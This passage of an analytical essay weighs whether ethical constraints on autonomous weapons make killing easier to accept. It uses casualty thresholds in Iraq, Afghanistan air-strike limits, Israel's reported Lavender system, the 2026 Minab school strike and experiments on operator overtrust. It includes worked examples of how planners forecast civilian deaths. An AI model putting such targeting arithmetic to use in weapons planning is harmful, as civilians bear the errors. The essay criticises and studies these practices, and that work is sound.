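His better example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy and his closest advisers had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe stumbled into war in 1914, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about the two wars he had taken part in. Fleischman believes the two leaders stepped back partly because they knew what war was like and that history would hold them responsible. This is plausible, but a governor inside a drone would not replace such leaders and could only change what they expected a war to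 be like.

Sparrow agrees that robots could make war more likely, because governments would have less fear of their own soldiers being killed. He adds that the same is true of remotely piloted drones. It is also true of robots with no ethical constraints. To blame the constraints, a critic has to show that leaders would hesitate to use the same robots without them.

### An older argument about the laws of war

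Other writers have made much the same case against the laws of war. In Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei says that armies should take no prisoners, because without such courtesies men would go to war only for something worth dying for. *The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) cites Yale law professor Paul Kahn's observation that these laws multiplied in the twentieth century just as war became more destructive than ever. This is weak evidence that the laws did any harm, because the destruction may have prompted governments to write more of them.

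Af Jochnick and Normand (1994) make a much fuller argument in *The Legitimation of Violence*. They contend that states deliberately wrote the laws of war to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values, and that the laws have therefore made violence easier. Their main example is the 1991 Gulf War, a 43-day campaign reputed to be one of the most legal wars ever fought. People took "legal" to mean "humane", and af Jochnick and Normand think this may have increased the destruction in Iraq.

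Most independent studies reportedly put the civilian death toll above 100,000. Totals that high generally include people who died of disease after the bombing wrecked power and water supplies. A lawyer reviewing a strike on one power station could easily leave those deaths out.

This part of their argument applies well to software. Arkin's governor estimates the deaths and damage around a bomb but does not count a hospital that loses its electricity the following week. Its rules would probably favour the army too, since armies would presumably ask their own lawyers to approve the code. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, explains that military lawyers start from military necessity and humanitarian lawyers from human dignity, and that they systematically disagree about what particular rules mean. But unlike a legal text, which cannot physically stop a pilot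 from pressing a button, a working governor can stop a robot from firing.

David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Of War and Law* (2006) that generals and humanitarians now share a legal vocabulary. They can debate whether a strike was proportionate while losing the sense that anyone chose to kill. Kennedy describes how professionals talk, but doesn't show that they kill more people as a result. But his description closely fits the governor, because an operator would see a ruling and the name of a rule.

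The architect Eyal Weizman, who investigates violence by states, argues in *The Least of All Possible Evils* (2011) that people who always look for the lesser evil can end up doing a great deal of evil. He discusses a rule from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that required approval from the top of the US government for strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. A strike expected to kill 29 could then look routine. This version of the objection applies best to software, because Arkin's governor also selects the lesser evil and then checks it against a fixed limit.

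In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that as the United States made its wars after 2001 less brutal, Americans found it easier to let them continue without end. He wants people to argue about whether to fight as much as about how, though he does not want crueller wars. But it is hard to prove that humane methods prolonged the wars, because the United States also had no conscription and lost relatively few soldiers, which would have muted protest anyway. If Moyn is right, the effect depends on the public believing that the war is clean, so even an ethical governor that didn't work could help to prolong a war if people trusted it.

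### Would the same reasoning condemn the Geneva Conventions?

A rule can comfort the people who wrote it and still work, as Ukraine's ban on full autonomy probably did to some extent. Motives are also hard to establish, which is a reason for caution about Fleischman's guess about consciences. Schwarz and Renic (2025) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a commentary on Heller's work, that authors' motivations "can be difficult to grasp with precision".

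The same reasoning would also count against rules that almost everyone wants to keep. According to Foreign Affairs' *War Unbound*, countries in earlier wars usually answered violations of the laws of war with their own, often by killing prisoners because they were close at hand. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid such reprisals against prisoners. They probably also ease soldiers' consciences and make war more acceptable to voters. If those effects were enough to condemn a rule, we would have to condemn the ban on killing prisoners.

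None of these critics wants to abandon the laws of war. Fleischman counts the Conventions among the barriers against barbarity that states have slowly negotiated. Af Jochnick and Normand say they do not condemn the effort to humanise war, and Renic and Schwarz value the rules because human judgement has so often failed. The critics therefore need to explain why a governor is different from those laws.

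Asaro argues that the laws of war make people think, and critics can add that a governor relieves them of that thinking. But the rule against killing prisoners is valuable largely because it leaves a soldier so little to consider. MinAI, the check that aborts an attack when a missile detects a red cross, also leaves the choice of target to a person.

A better answer for the critics is that the Conventions limit wars that states would fight anyway, whereas Arkin proposed the governor when armies could still have decided not to build the robots it was meant to control. Fleischman would rather follow the Ottawa treaty, whose members agreed to give up anti-personnel mines instead of fitting them with better triggers. When he wrote, 162 countries had ratified it.

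The critics' answer becomes weaker as the weapons spread. If Ukrainian experts are right about the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, people there already live within range of machines that pick their own targets, and a rule restraining those machines would not be the reason they exist. The answer remains strong for a country still deciding whether to buy such weapons.

### What each claim predicts

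Each of the four claims implies something that researchers could look for:

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints ease guilt | Operators feel less responsible, and check targets less, when software has cleared the attack | Operators feel as responsible as before, or check just as carefully |
| They win money and acceptance | Funders and voters back a weapon because it has ethical software, even if nobody has tested the software | Support depends on test results, or is just as high without the software |
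| They turn killing into technique | Officers approve almost any attack that falls within the limit | Officers often call off attacks that the rules permit |
| They make war tolerable | Governments start more wars, or prolong them, when their weapons have constraints | Governments use the same weapons as readily without constraints |

A constrained weapon must be compared with the same weapon without the constraint. Otherwise a critic might blame the governor for an effect of fighting at a distance or of keeping soldiers safe.

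The third claim also predicts that casualty estimates will cluster just below the threshold for special approval. Suppose strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians need such approval, and an army's records show 40 strikes with estimates from 25 to 29 but only two from 30 to 34. Its planners are evidently keeping their estimates below the threshold. They may have switched to smaller bombs, in which case the rule saved lives, or they may have understated their forecasts to avoid asking for approval. Investigators could find out which by comparing the forecasts with the number of civilians who died.

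Constraints could ease operators' guilt without causing any deaths, if operators kept checking every target. Experiments can measure both how guilty operators feel and whether they keep checking. The claim about war is the hardest to test, because wars are few and each has many causes. Researchers can ask people whether they would support an imaginary war fought with constrained robots, but the answers may be poor evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis.

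## Whether written limits on strikes have reduced civilian harm

No army has published combat results for an ethical governor, so outsiders cannot say how many attacks one has stopped, if any. The nearest evidence comes from air strikes, which armies have planned for decades under written limits, often using software. The record can show whether a limit restrains the organisation that adopts it, but because people approved these strikes, it cannot show whether a weapon acting alone would recognise a civilian.

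### How planners forecast civilian deaths

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US air forces used a computer model to estimate collateral damage. According to Human Rights Watch's *II. Conduct of the air war*, the model helped them find the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would do the most damage to the target with the fewest civilian casualties. The fuze matters because a bomb that buries itself before exploding throws less blast and metal sideways. Human Rights Watch (2003) also reports that planners typically attacked when they expected the fewest civilians to be present.

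In outline, planners forecast deaths by multiplying the floor area the blast would reach by the usual number of people per square metre at that hour and by the share of them likely to die. In an invented example, a bomb aimed at a headquarters would also reach 1,000 square metres of a block of flats. If planners assume two people per 100 square metres by day and six at night, and expect half of them to die, the forecast is 10 deaths by day and 30 at night. A smaller bomb that reached 600 square metres would reduce the night figure to 18.

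The estimate for the larger bomb also falls to 18 if an analyst assumes that 40 per cent of the residents have fled, though just as many people may be asleep in the building. The estimate depends even more on what planners think the target is. If they believe a building is a barracks, they count the people inside as combatants and leave them out of the estimate.

Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) describes the casualty threshold in use four years into the Iraq war, under which strikes expected to harm more civilians needed approval from someone more senior. Such a threshold only determines who must approve a strike, so it prevents none if the senior person always agrees. The table in Arkin's governor, by contrast, forbids some combinations of target and harm outright.

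### The thirty-death threshold in Iraq

Under the 2003 rule that Weizman discusses, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, reportedly had to authorise any strike expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, who recommended such strikes, recalls in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", while thirty meant going to Rumsfeld or the president. Common Dreams (2009) quotes Senator John Kerry giving the threshold as fifty in a question, perhaps through confusion with the number of strikes.

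General Michael Moseley, then the air force's second-in-command, reported that officers had asked for this clearance at least fifty times and had never been refused. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, who gives these figures in his book *Kill Chain*, calls the approval "pretty much pro forma".

Even with a perfect record of approvals, the threshold could still have saved lives if planners dropped or scaled down their worst proposals to avoid asking for permission. The record covers only the requests planners submitted, so investigators would need the abandoned plans to find out whether this happened.

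The evidence that the strikes themselves were a mistake is stronger. Human Rights Watch examined the fifty acknowledged attacks on Iraqi leaders and found that all of them had failed. These may not be the same fifty strikes that Moseley counted, although the two groups probably overlap. The Americans had located many of the leaders by intercepting their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, enough for dozens of houses. The Americans could use a model to calculate the damage around any one of those houses, but not to find out whether the leader was inside.

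The leadership strikes therefore produced no military advantage to weigh against the civilian deaths. Commanders are legally responsible for what they could reasonably have expected, so a strike is not unlawful just because it failed. But after twenty or thirty failures, they should have expected less military advantage from further strikes. Human Rights Watch criticises commanders for not properly assessing whether the attacks were working.

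Much of the harm also came from weapons that a threshold for individual air strikes would not have covered. Human Rights Watch (2006) blames hundreds of avoidable casualties on the leadership strikes and on cluster munitions, particularly those fired from the ground.

Human Rights Watch did not compare each estimate with the number of people who died. The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer to doing so for the later air war against Islamic State. For *The Uncounted* (2017), in the New York Times Magazine, they visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the American-led coalition acknowledged. They compared actual deaths with the coalition's count after the strikes, rather than with its forecasts, but planners who never learn of deaths cannot use them to correct later forecasts.

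### Pulling back in Afghanistan

The best evidence for restraint comes from Afghanistan. Stanley McChrystal, the American general who took command of NATO's force there in June 2009, issued a directive in July that sharply limited air strikes on houses and other places likely to contain civilians. Troops could still call in aircraft to save themselves if they had no other option. Otherwise, a unit taking fire from a house might have to pull back and let the fighters go.

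The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces:

| Year | Civilian deaths | Of which from air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |

Deaths from air strikes fell by 69 per cent in two years while the number of American troops roughly tripled, so it is hard to attribute the fall simply to a quieter war. But the comparison has no control group. NATO had already tightened its rules in 2008, and a larger force on the ground may have needed fewer bombs. The directive probably caused a good part of the fall, but the exact share is unknown.

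Many soldiers believed that the limits put them in more danger. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to nearly 500 in 2010. But the number of troops tripled, so the death rate per soldier stayed about the same, and many of the new arrivals were fighting in Taliban strongholds. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, concluded that they had fallen without adding to the troops' own losses.

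Restraint may also have protected some soldiers. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and colleagues, 2010) compared Afghan districts where violence had followed similar trends. It estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. This finding supports McChrystal's reason for the limit, but the study did not test the limit itself.

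The self-defence exception weakened the limits. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz ordered a strike on two stolen fuel tankers that a crowd had surrounded. He obtained the aircraft by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, when none were. The bombs killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians.

A robot has no life of its own to protect, so its designers could apply McChrystal's rule without the self-defence clause that the colonel abused. But the rule relied on people who could see the house and choose to walk away, and a drone would have to recognise that a family lived there.

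### Lavender and a permitted number of deaths

The Israeli army's reported methods in Gaza show that a numerical limit can do little to protect civilians when the permitted number is high and the checking is quick. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that scored how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

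These officers said the army checked a sample of the names, found about 90 per cent of them correct and then let staff rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

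They also described how software forecast those deaths. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. Nobody had to check how many people were in the house. The same adjustment lowered the forecast for the imaginary block of flats from 30 deaths to 18.

The army denied much of this. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it assessed proportionality for each strike. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot test their account of the 20 seconds. There is more support for their account of how many civilian deaths were permitted. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first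 day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people on the list and killed 15 civilians each time, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, about a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit. Nothing like that happened, but the limit was not what prevented it. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 of the intended targets would also have been the wrong people, and the army would have counted each of them as a fighter in its forecast.

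Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each attack. But an approval that only confirms the target's sex adds little to the software's choice. An autonomous weapon with the same target list and the same permitted number of civilian deaths would reach nearly the same result more quickly.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

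President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials say the full report has been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon plans to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the detailed public account therefore rests on anonymous officials.

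By their account, the school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old images which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, and only the full report could explain the discrepancy.

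Several checks could have caught the mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", although the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Pentagon also had specialists to map where civilians were and propose safer ways to attack, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of the specialists reviewed the school.

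The specialists' review had become routine but was never mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it would have led to a warning. The workload would have been unmanageable in any case, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the one remaining specialist had spent ten hours a day for a month reviewing them, each target would have received less than 18 minutes.

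Artificial intelligence seems to have played a part, though probably not the one that early critics assumed. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Officials said that it helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The school was already labelled as a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes, when it had once taken hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

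Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Former officials also blamed people rather than AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between the two, which fits the evidence best. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the false intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Apparently, Maven helped a nine-year-old error pass quickly through planning at Minab, and the people involved trusted it to do a check that it did not do.

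After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. Software could therefore do at least part of the missing check, though it might not do it well. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave commercial models satellite images of the Minab school taken as recently as 2025, and many regularly labelled it a military objective, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. These were simulations with general-purpose models, and Anthropic said that such use broke its rules and that today's systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

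A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

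A casualty threshold would probably not have helped. If the planners estimated casualties for a naval facility, they had no reason to include children. An autonomous weapon using the same database would have started with the same mistake.

### Bombing rules before and during the Second World War

Lawyers and strategists argued about how to restrain bombers long before anyone could automate them. Banta (2018), in *"The Sort of War They Deserve"?*, compares that argument with the one about military robots. In 1923 jurists, officers and diplomats from six countries drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which states never came close to ratifying. The rules would have allowed attacks on munitions factories and their workers, but banned any attack that could not avoid bombarding civilians indiscriminately.

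Banta partly blames the rules' failure on moral critics who wanted to abolish war and had no patience for regulating it. He takes this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that "mistakenly high and strict" principles are a trap. People who cannot live up to them may conclude that no limit is worth keeping. At the other extreme, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities would be more humane than trench warfare because it would end wars quickly.

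Many people took a position between these two. J. M. Spaight, a former British air ministry official, held that air forces should destroy the enemy's war economy and leave ordinary homes alone. He expected them to do so because factories and communications were "bigger game" than houses and shops. He was predicting which targets would bring the most military advantage, and he said little about what a commander must do if his crews could not hit the factory. During the war Britain bombed relatively unimportant cities while officials professed to follow the economic theory. In 1944 Spaight defended the campaign in *Bombing Vindicated* and denied that it was a barbarous war on civilians.

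Banta argues that Spaight and others gave moral cover to leaders who openly wanted to shatter German cities. The history partly supports the rationalisation claim, since it shows that officials could keep using the language of restraint after they had stopped practising it. It does not show that Britain would have bombed less if Spaight had said nothing. Sir Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command, openly said he wanted frightfulness.

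Some of the evidence also favours written rules. Air forces did not begin the Second World War with widespread terror bombing, and the unratified Hague Rules had some influence on commanders. Many of the ideas in the Hague Rules reappeared in 1977 in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Banta thinks that more work on such rules between the wars might have brought workable limits sooner.

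He also cites the philosopher Henry Shue's warning that as American weapons became more precise, the US military took a more permissive view of what counts as a military objective. This applies directly to better robots, because a more accurate weapon can spare the buildings near a target while the military using it expands the kinds of building it attacks.

### What separated restraint from approval

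McChrystal's directive changed how soldiers responded to fire from a house, while the Iraq threshold changed who had to approve a strike. This seems to be the most important difference between them, because an officer who has to find another way to fight can spare a family, but one who needs a more senior officer's approval may only delay the bomb. Arkin's governor could work in either way. Its table blocks attacks, but a commander who can raise the target's importance until the table permits an attack is in effect approving it himself.

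Limits also fared differently depending on who bore the burden of proof when people were unsure. McChrystal put it on whoever wanted to bomb. At Minab it fell on whoever wanted to stop, because the school stayed on the list unless someone objected, and the people most likely to object had lost their jobs. Speed matters too, since twenty seconds is too short to find out that a database is wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before Congress raised a related concern that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

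Counting the dead also mattered. The UN published figures every year in Afghanistan, so anyone could see whether the directive was working. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school in Minab. More than 120 days later, the military had not formally released any findings. Commanders who never learn that a forecast was wrong will probably make the next one in the same way.

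Software could supply one of these features better than a hurried staff. A governor could refuse any target whose latest photograph was more than three months old. This would only require comparing two dates, so its programmers would not have to define "civilian" or "excessive". At Minab such a rule would have sent the coordinates back to an analyst, unless someone had switched it off to get through a thousand targets in a day.

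## Whether constraints make killing easier to accept

Air strike records show how limits affected attacks that were already being planned, but not how many attacks went ahead because a limit had made officers, ministers or voters comfortable with them. Researchers have used opinion surveys and experiments in which people share a decision with a machine to study whether limits have this effect. Nearly all of this is laboratory evidence from volunteers who answered questions about imaginary strikes or played games for money, and very little comes from soldiers.

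### What people think of the weapons to begin with

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when a pollster simply describes them. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a poll of 18,795 people from December 2018, 61 per cent opposed using them in war and 22 per cent supported it. Opinion varied a good deal between countries, with half of Indian respondents in favour and Israelis split evenly at 41 per cent each.

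Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest average score in every country, but that score was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI is good for society, for example because it helps the economy grow. People who feared AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they think the technology is powerful and do not want their own army to be without it. People who believed machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but this belief made almost no difference to support for the six uses overall. Some public acceptance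 of military AI therefore probably depends on what people think of AI in everyday life, and would exist even if nobody had proposed an ethical governor.

### Telling people that the weapon is necessary or accurate

In 2013 the American political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons when she asked without giving any context. Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question and found 48 per cent opposed and 38 per cent in favour. He gave other respondents a reason to want the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He used a convenience sample, so his percentages may not match the American public's.

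Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour. Nobody in his experiment heard about robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already shown people to be opposed, and he wanted to find out how firm their opposition was. That is a fair defence of his experiment, but it leaves open how much of the extra support would remain after a news report that a robot had killed a family.

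Carpenter also says that 50 per cent stayed opposed after hearing Horowitz's reasons. That is slightly more than the 48 per cent who objected without hearing any reasons, so the 50 per cent figure can hardly come from the version that persuaded most people.

Her own survey is more useful here because it let people explain their answers. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own forces and showed little interest in sparing civilians. Opponents were more likely to give moral reasons. If ethical software changes any minds, they will probably be those of people who now object to the weapons, since most supporters already back them for other reasons.

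*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, provides the clearest measurement of how far opinion can move. In June 2022, 999 American adults answered an online survey about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group. In the scenario, a commander had to strike a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone flown by a human pilot or one whose software chose the target. Respondents said which drone he should use.

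When the scenario gave no error rates, only 7 per cent of respondents chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when the two drones' risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the piloted drone's risk was modestly higher. A much larger gap in accuracy added little more. Starting from 7 per cent, those odds correspond to roughly 13, 61 and 66 per cent of respondents.

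People had evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes than the piloted one. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. Respondents who scored high on concern for human dignity were less likely on average to choose the autonomous drone, but many set that concern aside once the drone was even modestly more accurate.

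Other experiments point the same way:

- Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of error. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.
- Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

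This result is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears, even though a claim about accuracy turned a tiny minority into a majority. The respondents in the Boko Haram scenario were choosing between two drones for the same strike, so the experiment measures how readily people accept a different weapon. If the error rates were true, switching to the autonomous drone would have put fewer villagers at risk, which is a good reason for people to change their minds. Nobody asked them whether the commander should call off the strike, or order more strikes because he had a better drone, so the results don't show whether they would accept more killing.

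### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments directly tested the rationalisation claim. In a direct test, researchers would describe the same drone, with the same error rate, to two groups and tell only one group that ethical software checked each shot. If that group was more supportive, the mention of the software alone would have reassured them, because the drone would be no safer.

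Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closest to testing this. One of their groups read that both drones were equally risky, and that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This promise of accountability made no significant difference to people's choice of drone, though a modest gain in accuracy did. The promise may have been too weak, and with 391 people in the two groups, the study could have missed a small effect. Most people do not seem to have assumed that the machine was already accountable. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but the people who said this were no less likely to choose it.

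*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) examines a constraint more directly, though with ordinary drones. In its survey experiment, respondents judged how legitimate strikes were when countries limited them to protect civilians, either unilaterally or together with other countries. Comparing the two can show which kind of constraint people trust more, but not whether a constraint that does nothing would reassure them.

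One hint that constraints might make killing easier to accept comes from polls on American drone strikes. According to Carpenter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps found that many polls had inflated support for the strikes by describing them as legal and effective, and that support dropped when the questions left those assumptions out. The word "legal" may have reassured people without making any strike safer, but Carpenter's summary doesn't show whether "legal" or "effective" raised support.

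Some researchers hoped that ethics would help keep military robots acceptable. In *Robots in War*, funded by the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) wanted to discuss the risks early with policymakers and the public "to head off a potential backlash that serves no one's interests". They compared this with biotechnology, where public anger over genetically modified foods had delayed progress. This is better evidence for Fleischman's suspicions about researchers' motives than he offered himself, although these researchers stated their aim openly and also wanted the robots to be safer.

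Their paper also contains evidence against the idea that ethical constraints secure funding for military robots. By then the US Congress had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The word "ethics" did not appear in the Pentagon's long-term plan for unmanned systems. Lawmakers and generals wanted these machines, most of which were at best partly autonomous, before anyone could offer them a working governor.

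### Taking a machine's word about whom to kill

Unlike voters, who only hear about a strike, an operator watches it on a screen and can still stop it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which volunteers tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a deliberately uncertain visual task and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion. Its disagreements were random, but participants still reversed their identifications. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and participants trusted the most human-looking version only modestly more than the least human-looking one. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, had earlier worked with Arkin on the ethical governor.

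Suppose a volunteer is right about 70 pictures out of 100, and the robot disagrees with half of the answers at random. It will contradict about 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. A volunteer who gives in every time will end up with about 50 correct answers, the same as would be expected from tossing a coin.

The effect of trusting a governor too much depends on whether it blocks or permits a shot. An operator who defers to it when it holds fire will spare some people who were lawful targets, and few critics would object. The danger is that an operator who thinks a man in a field may be a farmer might let the shot go ahead because the software has cleared it. Holbrook's volunteers deferred to a robot's identification of enemies, which is the sort of label that Arkin's governor gets from its perception software.

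*Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study that compared a robot adviser with a human one in military dilemmas. Participants in this study, by contrast, were suspicious of the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought the system might have useful information but would not rely on its moral reasoning. None of those with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly.

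The two findings may both be right. People seem willing to trust a machine on facts, such as whether someone is a fighter, but to doubt it on questions of right and wrong. They may also overestimate their own independence when they write about it afterwards. If so, calling a governor "ethical" could make operators warier of it, and a neutral display that reads "target confirmed" could be more persuasive. Sharkey's proposal to rename such software could then make operators less wary, a drawback he did not consider.

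None of this shows what a tired crew would do after a month of correct rulings. The Australian experiment with Athena AI used defence cadets, who are more like the people who would operate such weapons, but they too worked through scenarios in which nobody could die.

### Getting someone else to do it

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could gain by cheating and let them instruct a machine to do the work. Requests for cheating increased when people could get the machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do, which suggests that people find it easier to want something dishonest than to spell it out.

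This finding supports explicit constraints on weapons in one respect and counts against them in another. A rule such as "do not fire within 200 metres of a hospital" has to be spelled out, and anyone who deletes it knows what they are deleting. An instruction to "minimise losses while securing the town" lets a commander leave the morally troubling decisions to the machine. But a commander can be just as comfortably vague by raising a target's importance on Arkin's scale.

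The effect doesn't depend on computers. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by the economists Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to share out money for them. Participants tended to pick the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. The paper also cites a study by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person.

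Its own result, though, was the opposite. Delegating to artificial agents made people more generous in a collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group must put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what its members have kept. One possible reason is that people who must set an agent's behaviour beforehand are less tempted to hold back during the game. Arkin similarly hoped that lawyers would write the governor's rules calmly, before anyone started shooting.

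So delegation does not always make people behave worse. The effect probably depends on whether they have to state what they want and on what they stand to gain. All these experiments involved money, and someone who would lie for a small profit might still refuse to kill for one. Soldiers, however, act under orders and often in fear, conditions that no laboratory could ethically reproduce.

### Who ends up with the blame

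A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish applied the idea to accidents in automated systems. In her "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, now flying by hand at night, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish pointed to the years of automation that had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and to a design that gave them control at the worst moment.

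The person who supervises an autonomous weapon could easily end up in the same position. In Arkin's design, the operator types their name to accept responsibility and can stop a shot from the console. If a drone's software labels a bus a troop carrier and the drone destroys it two seconds later, an inquiry will find that the operator accepted responsibility and did not stop the shot. Finding out who trained the software or set its certainty threshold would take more work.

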